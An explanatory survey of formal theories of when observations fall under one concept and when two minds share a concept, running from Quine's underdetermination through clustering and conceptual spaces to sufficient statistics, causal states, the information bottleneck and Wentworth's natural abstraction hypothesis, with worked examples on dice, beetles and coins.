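# When clusters of observations count as the same concept: formal theories of abstraction and how to test them

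## The question, and the probability needed to state it

Formal theories of abstraction are mathematical accounts of when a group of observations falls under one concept, and of when two minds that describe the world differently still share a concept. Most come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and they take up an older problem from the philosophy of science. The blog post *A Test Suite for Concepts* opens with a human and a robot standing in front of the same tree. Both take in light from it and can predict that its leaves will move in the wind and its trunk will not. What would make it true that each has the concept "tree"? And if they talked about the tree, would they be talking about the same thing?

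The answer depends partly on what a concept is, which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), some identify a concept with a mental representation, some with an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about cats), and some with an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. If the concept "tree" is an ability, then a human and a robot who recognise and predict trees equally well both have it, which nearly settles the question. If it is a representation, they might do equally well using quite different internal structures. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, adds that one concept can have different mental representations in different people, so a part-by-part comparison of two minds could miss a concept they share. Alignment researchers who work on abstraction mostly study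 the internal model a mind uses to make predictions, but they compare two such models by the information in them rather than their physical form, so a brain and a computer can share a concept.

### Three questions about one tree

The tree case contains three separate questions.

- When do several observations fall under one concept? The robot sees an oak at noon, the same oak at dusk and a birch across the road. Something has to justify treating two of these sightings as one object and all three as cases of one kind.
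- When do two world-models contain the same concept? The human may think of trees by their leaves and bark, and the robot by variables that no human has a word for. There may still be a translation between them, or there may not.
- When does a concept fit the world? Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy shared the concept of an epicycle, a small circle on which a planet supposedly travels while the circle itself moves around the earth. They understood one another perfectly well, and no planet moves that way.

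In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a concept "binds" to reality when it lets its owner predict new cases. Someone who has the concept "tree", for example, can recognise an unfamiliar tree and guess its properties. Memorising a list of past trees would not count. The post also lists examples for testing any theory, ranging from a particular ball and a container of gas, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. Theorists have mostly worked at the physical end of that range. Doubts arise even there. One reader of the post suspected that "chair" belongs to a different class from "dog", because stools, recliners and airplane seats have in common only that a person can sit on them.

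### Agreement on every prediction

Comparing two world-models is difficult because a mind's predictions do not determine its concepts. The usual reference for this point is the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. His *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) gives a small example, which Adeel (2015) quotes at length in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*. Quine exchanges the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. Assuming neither word appears in any report of an observation, every prediction stays the same. Yet the two versions contradict each other, since one affirms of electrons what the other denies.

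Most people would say that these are two wordings of one theory, and Quine agreed. He counted two versions as the same theory if they imply the same observations and if the terms of one can be reinterpreted to make it logically equivalent to the other. Here, switching the words "electron" and "molecule" back makes the versions equivalent. The chapter *Underdetermination in Science* offers Celsius and Fahrenheit as another harmless difference of notation. It contrasts such cases with the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus. Both seemed for a time to account for the available observations of the planets, but Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and Copernicus put the sun there.

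More data will often settle a disagreement between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who knows only that a friend spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That person cannot tell how many of each the friend bought, but could find out by looking in the bag. If two theories agree on every possible observation, however, no further data can decide between them.

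Quine changed his mind about how common that situation is. Adeel reports that Quine once thought rival theories could fit all observations, past, present and future, and still be impossible to reconcile by reinterpretation. By 1975 Quine considered this general claim untenable and kept a practical one: a finite theory that covers infinitely many observations may need extra material to complete it, scientists have some freedom in choosing that material, and they may never find the reinterpretation that would reconcile two choices. Adeel thinks this retreat was unnecessary because it relied on a misreading of a theorem in logic. The practical claim is still a problem for comparing a human with a machine, because a translation that exists but can't be found doesn't help someone who wants to know what the machine is thinking about.

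Quine's test also has a technical flaw. In *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson consider two theories of a world with exactly one object. In both theories the object has property P, but only the stronger theory settles whether it also has property Q, which it does. Reinterpreting "P" in the weaker theory as "P and Q" turns it into the stronger one, so Quine's test counts the two as the same even though the weaker theory leaves Q open. The test can even give different verdicts depending on which theory one starts from. Barrett and Halvorson therefore require translations in both directions, such that translating a sentence there and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original. Showing that two minds share a concept, and not merely that one can imitate the other, requires a two-way condition of this kind.

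### A die of unknown bias

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) restates Quine's problem for two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned to make the same predictions about some part of the world but may use different internal variables to do so. One of the paper's examples, a die of unknown bias, is enough to introduce the probability terms needed to state this version of the problem.

Suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times. Each roll is an observable, a random variable that stands for something an agent sees or measures. The first roll is X1, the second X2, and each takes one of six values. The bias of the die is the list of probabilities with which it lands on each face. Since the six probabilities sum to 1, five of them specify the bias. Nobody sees the bias itself; it is a latent variable, or latent, which is a variable that a model posits to explain the observables. A latent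 is usually written Λ. A world-model is an agent's probability distribution over the observables, together with the latents it uses to produce them.

Alice begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so her probability for a six on the first roll is 1/6. If the first roll is a six, her probability for another rises to 2/7, because the six is slight evidence that the die favours sixes. After n rolls of which k were sixes, her probability that the next roll is a six is (k + 1)/(n + 6).

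Things change if a reliable source tells Alice the bias. Say the die lands on six half of the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Her probability for a six on the second roll is now 1/2, whatever the first roll showed. The rolls depend on each other while the bias is unknown and stop doing so once it is known. The name for this is conditional independence, and the condition is

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ),

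where the bar means "given". The bias accounts for everything the rolls have to do with one another.

Information theory supplies a way to say how much one variable has to do with another. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to state the value of a variable:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. For Alice's first roll all six faces are equally likely and the entropy is log2 6, or 2.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is what remains of the entropy of Y, on average, once X is known. After Alice has seen one roll, the entropy of the next is 2.522 bits. The difference between the two figures is the mutual information of the rolls:

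I(X1;X2) = H(X2) − H(X2|X1) = 0.063 bits.

One roll therefore gives almost no information about another. But under Alice's model, the first 500 rolls and the last 500 have between 12 and 13 bits of mutual information, because each half gives a good estimate of the same bias. Once the bias is known, the mutual information falls to zero, both between single rolls and between the two halves.

The last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

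D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log2(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe events using a code designed for Q when they follow P. Treating the loaded die above as fair takes 0.42 extra bits per roll, while treating a fair die as the loaded one takes 0.35, so the order of P and Q matters. Mutual information is a special case: the divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Divergence also lets theorists measure conditional independence by degree. Real variables are seldom exactly independent given anything, and Wentworth and Lorell use a divergence in bits to measure how close a latent comes to making them so.

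The blog post *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* treats even visible objects, such as trees and balls, as latents, because people infer them from sensory data. The eye receives a changing pattern of light, and a child goes well beyond that data in inferring that there is one round object, which will fly as a unit when thrown and will probably bounce. The general concept of a ball is even further from anything visible. On this account, nearly every concept in a working world-model is a latent in the same sense as the bias of the die.

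The post claims that capable agents behave approximately as if they had a probabilistic model, and that the approximation is closer the more strongly selection or training has rewarded good prediction. A brain or neural network need not contain explicit tables of probabilities, and human reasoning is full of shortcuts. This claim is a working assumption, and the theorems apply to real minds only as far as it holds.

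### The same rolls without a bias

The die also gives a probabilistic version of Quine's problem that is less trivial than exchanging two words. Suppose Bob predicts the same 1,000 rolls with a model that doesn't include a bias for the die. He imagines an urn that starts with six balls, numbered 1 to 6. For each roll, he draws a ball at random, takes its number as the result, and puts it back with a new ball of the same number. Each result therefore makes the same number more likely on later rolls.

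Consider the sequence six, six, one. In Bob's model its probability is 1/6 × 2/7 × 1/8, or 1/168. Alice has to average over all possible biases, and her answer is also 1/168. The agreement is no accident. For any sequence of n rolls in which the six faces come up n1, n2, … n6 times, both models give the probability

5! × n1! × n2! × … × n6! / (n + 5)!

and so no series of rolls, however long, will ever favour Alice over Bob.

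The two models differ internally. Alice's latent is a fixed property of the die, which the rolls reveal but do not alter. Bob's is a collection of balls that grows with each roll, so renaming cannot turn one latent into the other. An experimenter who could intervene in the mechanism to cancel the effect of an earlier roll might be able to tell which model was right, but someone who observes only the rolls cannot.

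Even so, Bob's model has something in common with Alice's. After 500 rolls, the share of sixes among the balls in his urn is exactly the probability that she assigns to a six on the next roll. If the rolls went on forever, the shares in the urn would settle at fixed values, and the probability distribution over those values is exactly Alice's prior over biases. Bob's model therefore contains something very close to the bias, though he has no name for it and never put it there. It now seems possible to measure whether he "has the concept" of bias by how many bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain for someone who knows Bob's. That number depends on how many rolls the urn has recorded, and therefore on which observables the two are trying to explain.

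### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Quine's argument shows that minds with the same predictions could differ internally, but not that they usually do. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every conceivable meaning. They must have ruled out most candidates before hearing the word. This suggests that people arrive at similar concepts on their own, and research on neural networks has found evidence that machines may too.

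The alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this idea into a research programme in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and restated it the following year in *The Pragmascope Idea*. The hypothesis consists of three claims:

1. Parts of the world that are far apart interact through summaries much smaller than the parts themselves.
2. Many kinds of mind converge on these summaries, or on some subset of them.
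3. The concepts that people use are among them.

The first is a claim about physics, and Wentworth's examples are physical. When balls bounce around in a box without friction, tiny uncertainties about their initial positions soon grow until those positions are useless for prediction. Only the balls' total energy, their number and the volume of the box remain useful. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. "Far away" can also apply to things that aren't separated in space, as in the die example, where rolls take the place of atoms. Under Alice's model, a full record of 500 rolls has an entropy of about 1,060 bits, but it shares only 12 or 13 bits of mutual information with the other 500 rolls. A count of how often each face came up preserves all of that shared information.

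Convergence bears on Quine's problem because, if it is true, most of the strange internal structures that would fit the data are ones that no actual mind uses. Wentworth hoped to prove theorems about which minds learn which summaries, but in 2021 he was not sure what the theorems should state. One reader of *The Pragmascope Idea* asked for a proof that abstraction in Wentworth's sense is a crucial ingredient of learning. According to the reply, nobody had yet definitively shown that many kinds of mind converge on it. Convergence is also restricted because latents belong to an environment, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes explicit. Visitors from another planet would not arrive with the concept of a dog, though they might acquire it after looking around. Language models have learned mostly from human text rather than from the physical world, so their environment also differs from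 a person's.

The claim about human concepts is the easiest to doubt. It is plausible for "tree" and "temperature", but for "honesty" or "monogamy" it is much less clear what the distant parts of the world are, or what summary connects them. Wentworth's wording also became more cautious. In his 2021 version, the small summaries were "exactly" the concepts that people typically use, and different minds would learn approximately the same ones. His 2022 version requires only that minds use subsets of the summaries, so two minds could share some concepts and not others. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of the programme by Chan, Lang and Jenner, separates the general hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. The distinction is useful because the hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics is wrong.

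Alignment researchers have two practical reasons to care about this question. The first is to interpret a model's reasoning. Researchers can already locate some individual concepts inside neural networks, but to follow a whole chain of reasoning they would need to know which internal structures correspond to which human concepts, and when to conclude that none does. The second is to refer to human concepts inside a machine. As Wentworth notes, people care about trees, cars and other people, not about the detailed physical state of the world. An instruction to protect trees has to refer to something in the machine's world-model. If the machine has a latent that matches the human concept, a designer can try to point to it. If the nearest latent is only a rough match, the machine may protect something that isn't a tree but resembled one in every case anyone had checked.

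## Concepts as clusters of similar things

An obvious reason to put an oak and a birch under one concept is that they are more like each other than either is like a lamp post. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this idea geometrically in a blog post, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). His argument has four premises.

1. Every object corresponds to a point in a space that has one dimension for each characteristic. A robin has a position on the mass dimension, another on the volume dimension and millions more for its DNA.
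2. Real objects fill this space unevenly. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near one another, eagles and falcons form a cluster nearby, and penguins and ostriches lie further out.
3. People notice the dense regions and form categories that roughly match them. The structure in the world comes first and the category follows.
4. A word points to such a region, and a definition is a way of leading a listener there.

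A good category may therefore have no definition that fits every case. Describing birds as "feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but a listener will still think of the right animals. Yudkowsky also discusses the word "mother". In the central case, a woman conceives a child, gives birth to it and brings it up. An egg donor, a surrogate and an adoptive mother each do only part of this, so they are further from the centre of the category and belong to it to a lesser degree.

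Grouping things into clusters requires a measure of distance. Yudkowsky's picture of the birds uses one that matches, as well as possible, how similar things seem to people. That is reasonable for explaining human words, but using it to compare a human's concepts with a robot's assumes that the robot finds the same things similar.

### Ten weak clues

A small calculation shows why such categories are useful. Suppose two equally common kinds of beetle differ in ten features, such as length, weight and head width. The average for each feature is one standard deviation higher in the first kind than in the second, where the standard deviation measures how much beetles of the same kind typically vary. Within each kind, every feature follows a bell curve and the features are independent of one another.

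If one feature is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, the first kind averages +0.5 and the second −0.5. The best rule is to guess the first kind if the score is positive and the second if it is negative, which misclassifies about 31% of beetles. The two bell curves overlap so much that a chart of the whole population has a single hump, with no sign of two kinds.

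With all ten features, the best rule is to add the scores and classify by the sign of the total. The total averages +5 for the first kind and −5 for the second. Its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, because independent variations partly cancel out. Each average is therefore 1.58 standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for a single feature, and the error rate falls to about 6%. With twenty such features it would be about 1%.

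Suppose only the first kind is poisonous. A person who knows this can take ten harmless measurements of a beetle, decide which kind it belongs to, and be right about the poison 94% of the time. The category lets people use some of a beetle's properties as evidence about others, including ones nobody has checked in that beetle. It also saves memory, since the name of the kind can replace the ten measurements.

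The example also supports Yudkowsky's view of definitions. Only about one beetle in forty falls on its own kind's side of the midpoint for all ten features, so nearly every beetle is an exception to some rule about its kind, yet the category still predicts well. This result depends on the features being independent within each kind. If all ten were measures of body size that rose and fell exactly together, using ten would be no better than using one, and the error would stay at 31%.

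### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a more exact theory, in which concepts are regions of a "conceptual space" and distance represents dissimilarity. A region counts as natural only if it is convex, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in the region. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) illustrate this in *Conceptual spaces* with colour, which has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can work out the layout of the space from people's judgements of which colours look alike. Green is a convex region because any shade between two greens is also green.

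Grouping each object with the nearest of several typical examples, measured by straight-line distance, always produces clusters that lie in convex regions. The rule for the beetles also divides their ten-dimensional space into two convex halves.

Gärdenfors hoped that convexity would exclude artificial concepts such as "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. In a space of colour and time, the grue region jumps from green to blue at that date, so it isn't convex. But this result depends on the choice of dimensions. For someone who used "grue" as a basic term, the "green" region would jump instead. Gärdenfors raised the worry that people could make their favourite properties count as natural by choosing a suitable space. He answered that the basic dimensions aren't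 a free choice, because they developed through people's successful and unsuccessful dealings with the world.

Scholz and Vosgerau think the theory can narrow the abundance of possible groupings, because convexity and some requirements of mental economy can exclude contrived concepts such as "cat or electron". But they think it can't guarantee that the remaining concepts correspond to anything objective, because its criteria concern only how minds represent things. For example, people can represent orcs as economically as they represent dogs, so the theory would probably count both as natural. The appeal to evolution doesn't help much, in their view, because evolution rewards survival rather than truth, and human colour categories are quite unlike the physical spectrum of light. They propose adding a requirement that natural concepts refer to properties people discover by interacting with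 the world, above all through scientific measurement.

This objection is serious if the question is whether a concept fits the world, but less so if the question is whether two minds share it, since two readers of fantasy novels can share the concept of an orc. Yudkowsky's version also avoids the orc problem, because his clusters consist of actual things. A more direct limitation for comparing minds is that conceptual spaces work best for concepts close to perception, such as colours and tastes. Gärdenfors admits that functional properties, which are important to a concept like "chair", are a puzzle for his theory. The dimensions of an abstract scientific concept are also hard to specify.

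### The ugly duckling

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s shows why comparing things in every respect at once doesn't remove the need to choose dimensions. Imagine a universe that contains only two swans and a duckling. There are eight possible groups of these three things, counting the empty one. The two swans are together in exactly two groups, the pair of swans and the whole trio. The first swan and the duckling are also together in exactly two, their own pair and the trio. If every group corresponds to a property, a swan shares as many properties with the duckling as with the other swan.

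Clusters that are obvious in a list of features disappear if every logical combination of those features counts equally as a property. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different profiles, and each set of profiles defines a property, such as "has feathers or can't swim", so there are 2^1,024 properties. Any two different profiles agree on exactly half of these properties, whether they differ on one of the original ten features or on all ten.

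Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the argument into three premises. The first is Watanabe's theorem, that any two distinguishable things share the same number of possible descriptions as any other two. The second is that every possible description corresponds to a property. The third is that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. If resemblance is the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has, it equals one third for any two things in a finite universe. Hardly anyone can believe that all pairs of things resemble each other equally, so at least one premise must be rejected.

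Many philosophers would reject the second premise and recognise only a select few properties, but Blumson shows that this is difficult. David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and" but not those formed with "or". If something has the properties "red" and "square", it also has the property "red and square". But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which makes it an "or" property, so his rules exclude it. As a result, each thing has at most one property, and any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. David Lewis's short list consists of fundamental physical properties, such as charge and mass, but ordinary objects don't usually resemble one another in those respects.

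Blumson prefers to give up the third premise and let properties have different weights. He requires that a combination formed with "and" weigh at least as much as its parts, and one formed with "or" no more than its parts. "Red or orange" can still weigh more than "yellow or purple", as it should. He does not settle whether the weights reflect what matters to people, as Goodman holds, or objective naturalness, as Lewis holds. The weights strongly affect which things count as similar. With enough weight on being striped, a zebra resembles a barber's pole more than it resembles a horse.

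In the abstract of *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats Goodman's grue and his own ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about logic and language. In both, which things count as similar depends on which descriptions one takes as basic, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer green to grue or feathers to "feathers or can't swim".

Experience might give a reason to count some attributes more than others. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) studies agents who predict from similar past cases and learn from the same data how much each attribute should count. With many observations and few relevant variables, the best weights are unique, so rational agents with the same observations are likely to agree. When there are many variables relative to observations, several sets of weights usually tie for best, and finding one is computationally hard. Yudkowsky's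 space has millions of dimensions for DNA alone, so it falls into the second case unless something first reduces the number of variables.

### From distances to groups

Even an agreed measure of distance doesn't determine the clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers any procedure that takes the distances between a set of objects and divides the objects into groups. He sets out three properties that such a procedure might be expected to have:

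- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, so it makes no difference whether one measures in miles or kilometres.
- Richness: every possible division of the objects is the right answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

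No procedure has all three properties when there are at least two objects. Richness requires that some set of distances puts every object in a group of its own. Consistency requires that increasing any of those distances leaves the groups unchanged, because every pair of objects is already in different groups. Multiplying any other set of distances by a large enough number makes them all exceed the original ones, so the procedure must also leave every object alone for the multiplied distances and, by scale invariance, for the unmultiplied ones. The procedure therefore gives the same grouping whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

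Practical methods therefore violate at least one of the three axioms. A method that always produces five clusters isn't rich, and one that joins anything less than a metre apart isn't scale invariant. Consistency is perhaps the easiest axiom to reject. Suppose all birds became more alike, but robins became much more like other robins, and penguins much more like other penguins. It would be reasonable to start treating robins and penguins as separate groups, but that would violate consistency. Other researchers have since modified the axioms so that at least one standard method satisfies them all.

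Kleinberg's theorem is consistent with clusters being real, and most methods will find two groups that are compact and far apart. But two minds can start from the same distances and form different groups, without either making a mistake, because their methods violate different axioms. Human concepts are also nested, so one animal is a robin, a bird and a vertebrate, whereas a procedure of Kleinberg's type returns groups at only one level.

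A related difficulty is that similarity is not transitive. A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. In a row of paint samples that runs from red to yellow in steps too small to see, each sample looks the same as its neighbours, but the ends are plainly different. Belonging to the same sharply defined category is transitive, so similarity alone can't define such a category. Grafe (2021), in *On the epistemological significance of arguments from non transitive similarity*, argues that non-transitive relations are methodologically as respectable as transitive ones, but he connects them only with "types" and not with predicates.

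A clustering method that joins all neighbours will put the whole row of paint samples into one group. A method that limits the distance between any two members has to cut the row between two samples that nobody can tell apart. Convexity doesn't determine where to cut, because the whole row is convex and so is every unbroken piece of it. Gärdenfors and Igor Douven have proposed that the best boundaries balance being informative with being economical. But Scholz and Vosgerau note that a space might have several equally good divisions, for instance if rotating the boundaries makes the division no worse.

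Adding features sometimes breaks a chain. The beetles form one continuous hump on any single feature, but on all ten together the centres of the two kinds are 3.16 standard deviations apart, far enough to leave a thinner region between two peaks. Some beetles still fall in that region, but so few that the exact position of the boundary matters little. For colours, there may be no further feature that opens a gap. If so, the cluster theory leaves the boundary to be set by convention or by the makeup of the eye.

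### The circularity objection

One objection to explaining concepts as clusters is that only someone who already has the concept would choose the features that produce the cluster. Suppose someone looking for the concept "dog" records each animal's genome, fur and bark, and the dogs form a cluster. She presumably chose those features, rather than the animal's distance from the nearest post office, because she already knew what dogs are like.

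The theory also appears circular in another way, because we learn the general properties of dogs by looking at dogs but need those properties to decide which animals are dogs. John Wentworth replies that this circularity is harmless, like that of two equations with two unknowns. One equation gives each cluster's members from the data and the cluster's parameters, such as its average and spread, and the other gives the parameters from the data and the members. A standard algorithm for the beetles would guess two averages, assign each beetle to the nearer one, recalculate each average from its assigned beetles, and repeat until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, but there are usually only a few stable ones.

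Wentworth gives two answers to the question of which features to use. The first is that the choice hardly matters for a good concept. Clustering animals by their genomes alone picks out nearly the same dogs as clustering them by face, fur and barking. The second, more fundamental answer is that a cluster is good when its members are independent of one another given the cluster's parameters, just as rolls of a die are independent given its bias.

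The same idea applies to the features of a single beetle. In the mixed population, any two features have a correlation of 0.2, because a long beetle is more likely to be of the first kind and therefore to be heavy. Among beetles of one kind, the correlation is zero. The features are independent given the kind, a condition that theorists call mediation. As a test of clusters, mediation has a clear advantage over distance because it doesn't require starting with a human sense of similarity. Recording weight in ounces, or squaring it, changes the distances between beetles but not whether their features are independent.

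Wentworth extends the idea to the features themselves. A mind that starts with raw camera pixels can look for summaries that make different parts of the image independent, treat those summaries as features, and then look for further summaries that make the features independent. If this works, features and concepts both come from patterns in the data, and the objection no longer applies. He expects that transformations of the pixels that reveal such independence will usually correspond to real regularities, but he has not proved it. The process also needs some initial division of experience into variables, such as pixels.

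Independence alone is too easy to achieve. If each beetle had its own category containing a complete description of it, other beetles would provide no further information about it. So a theory also has to limit what a category may contain. In other cases the condition is too strict, because two puppies from the same litter resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs do not explain. Adding breeds explains some of the resemblance and adding litters explains more, but the condition doesn't indicate which of these levels should count as a concept.

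Not all categories are as robust as "dog". Dolphins cluster with fish if the features are body shape and habitat, and with other mammals if the features are anatomy and ancestry. Both clusters are real, and more data about dolphins will not remove either. A sailor predicting where an animal will swim and a vet predicting how it will respond to a drug have good reason to group it differently.

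## Concepts as summaries that keep what predicts

The sailor and the vet classify the dolphin differently because they want to predict different things. This suggests defining a concept as a set of observations that support the same predictions. Statisticians have used a version of this idea since the 1920s.

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times to estimate its bias p, the probability of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If the flips are independent, any sequence with k heads has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), whatever order the heads came in. So HHHHHTTTTT and TTTTTHHHHH are equally good evidence about every possible bias, although they differ in all ten places. As *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) explains, the number of heads and the number of flips carry as much information as the full record. Statisticians call such a summary f a sufficient statistic for a parameter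 θ:

P(θ | data) = P(θ | f(data)).

The full record is also sufficient, so a sufficient statistic need not compress the data. A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest grouping of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter. The ratio of the probability of a sequence with k heads to that of a sequence with j heads is (p/(1 − p))^(k − j), which varies with p unless k equals j. Merging sequences with different counts would therefore lose information about p, so the minimal statistic groups the 1,024 sequences into 11 classes, one for each count from 0 to 10.

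If every bias is equally likely at the start, the full record has an entropy of 8.45 bits and the count has 3.46. The other 4.99 bits describe the order of the flips and give no further information about the bias.

The classes depend on the question. Suppose the coin is either fair or three times as likely to land on one side as on the other, with each side equally likely to be the favored one, and the only question is whether the coin is fair. Three heads in ten flips is then the same evidence as seven, and the 11 classes merge into 6. The classes also depend on the model. If the coin wears down and its bias drifts, the order of the flips matters and the count of heads is no longer sufficient.

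### Grouping pasts by their futures

A mind watching the world usually has no list of parameters to estimate, but it can try to predict what it will observe next. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a theory on this in 1989, which became known as computational mechanics. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* gives the central definition. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same distribution over futures:

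P(future | past) = P(future | past′), for every possible future.

The resulting classes of pasts are called the "causal states" of the process. "Causal" has a weaker meaning here than usual, since it refers only to what tends to follow what.

One simple process emits zeros and ones but never two zeros in a row. After a one, the next symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one, and after a zero it must be a one. Only 144 of the 1,024 strings of length ten can occur. Strings that end in the same symbol give the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the 144 pasts fall into two causal states, identified by the last symbol. According to *Robust inference of memory structure for efficient quantum modelling of stochastic processes* (2019), pasts with the same last symbol always belong to the same causal state when a process is Markovian, meaning that its next symbol depends only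 on the current one.

Other processes need a longer memory. In one such process, ones always come in runs of even length. After an even number of ones since the last zero, the next symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one; after an odd number, it must be a one. There are again two causal states, but no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell them apart. Grouping pasts by resemblance would put a zero followed by six ones together with a zero followed by seven, although only the first can come right before a zero.

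Shalizi and Crutchfield prove several things about causal states:

- They predict the future as well as the entire past does.
- Past and future are independent given the causal state, which is the mediation condition again.
- The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so an observer can update the summary without going back over old data.
- Any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states, apart from cases of probability zero.

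*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) adds that causal states store less information than any other optimal set of states.

These results partly solve the problem of Alice and Bob, who predicted the rolls of a die using a bias and an urn respectively. Causal states depend only on the distribution of the observables, which is the same in both models, so the models share the same causal states. After 500 rolls, two records are equivalent if they have the same count for each face. Bob's urn stores those counts. Alice might store the counts or the full record of rolls, but either way her memory determines the counts. If the rolls had been going on forever, the causal state would be the long-run share of each face, which is the bias. So two minds that summarise the past and predict perfectly both contain the causal state, though they may also contain other information.

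However, a causal state is a poor match for a concept in one respect. It summarises everything in the past that matters for the future. For someone looking at a street, this single variable covers the tree, the traffic and the weather. The theory guarantees that two perfect predictors agree about the variable as a whole, but it doesn't divide the variable into parts such as "tree".

### Agents that act

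An agent needs to predict what would happen under different actions. Computer scientists use bisimulation for this. Two states of an environment are bisimilar if every action has the same immediate results in both, and the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. The definition refers to the classes it defines, but for a finite environment one can compute them by first grouping states with the same immediate results, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members lead to different groups, until nothing changes. For a cleaning robot whose task depends only on dirt, two rooms that differ only in wallpaper would end up in the same class.

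The grouping also depends on which actions the agent considers. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give the example of a hidden switch. One action resets it at random, the other leaves it alone, and after each the agent gets an unreliable reading of the switch. An agent that might leave the switch alone for any length of time could collect any number of readings. Each surplus of "on" readings over "off" readings justifies a different degree of confidence, so the environment has infinitely many causal states. But an agent that always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice gets at most three readings between resets, so a finite number of states is enough to predict everything it will actually observe.

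Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own experience may not describe how the environment would respond to other behaviour. It also follows that two agents in the same environment could have different minimal summaries just because they behave differently.

### Predictions that are nearly the same

Real predictions are rarely exactly equal, and the definition of causal states is very sensitive to small differences. For example, a process that emits a zero with probability 0.50 after a one and 0.49 after a zero has two causal states. Remembering the current state takes almost exactly 1 bit, but that bit provides only about 0.00007 bits of information about the next symbol. If the 0.49 were 0.50, the process would be a fair coin, with one causal state and nothing to remember.

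Grouping pasts whose predictions differ by less than some tolerance runs into the same problem as the row of paint samples. After k heads in ten flips, someone who initially considered every bias of the coin equally likely assigns a probability of (k + 1)/12 to heads on the next flip. With a tolerance of 0.1, four heads are equivalent to five, and five to six, but four are not equivalent to six.

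The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, puts a price on detail instead. Let X be the data, Y the thing to predict, and T a summary of X. The method looks for the way of assigning summaries to data that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about Y. Each additional bit about Y justifies keeping up to β additional bits about the data. When β is small, the best summary keeps nothing about the data. As β grows without limit, the best summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

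The ten coin flips show what happens in between. The table compares four possible summaries, using the next flip as Y.

| Summary | Memory (bits) | Information about the next flip (bits) | Best of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 6.4 |
| Whether there were more than five heads | 0.99 | 0.156 | 6.4 to 17 |
| 0–3, 4–6 or 7–10 heads | 1.57 | 0.190 | 17 to 58 |
| The exact number of heads | 3.46 | 0.223 | above 58 |

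The coin alone doesn't determine which row is best, because the exchange rate β depends on how much memory the agent has and how much it gains from a better prediction. A human and a robot could therefore watch the same coin, reason perfectly and end up with different categories. In some systems one summary stays best over a wide range of β, because coarser summaries predict much worse and finer ones only slightly better. Two agents whose values of β both fall in that range would then agree. The method doesn't guarantee that such a range exists, and it also requires someone to choose Y.

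### Information relevant far away

In his early theory of abstraction, John Wentworth proposes everything far away as a general choice of Y. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he gives the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The chip contains a huge number of changing voltages, but predicting what will appear on the screen requires only the two numbers and the operation. Likewise, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only each star's mass and the position of its centre matter.

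An abstraction of some nearby variables is then a summary f that keeps all the information they have about distant ones:

P(far | near) = P(far | f(near)).

This is a sufficient statistic in which the distant variables replace the parameter. "Far" can mean distance in space, in time or in a network of influences. Wentworth also proposes a version for planning, in which the summary must predict the effects of actions too. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the second half of the trip knowing only which highway they will take and roughly when they will reach it.

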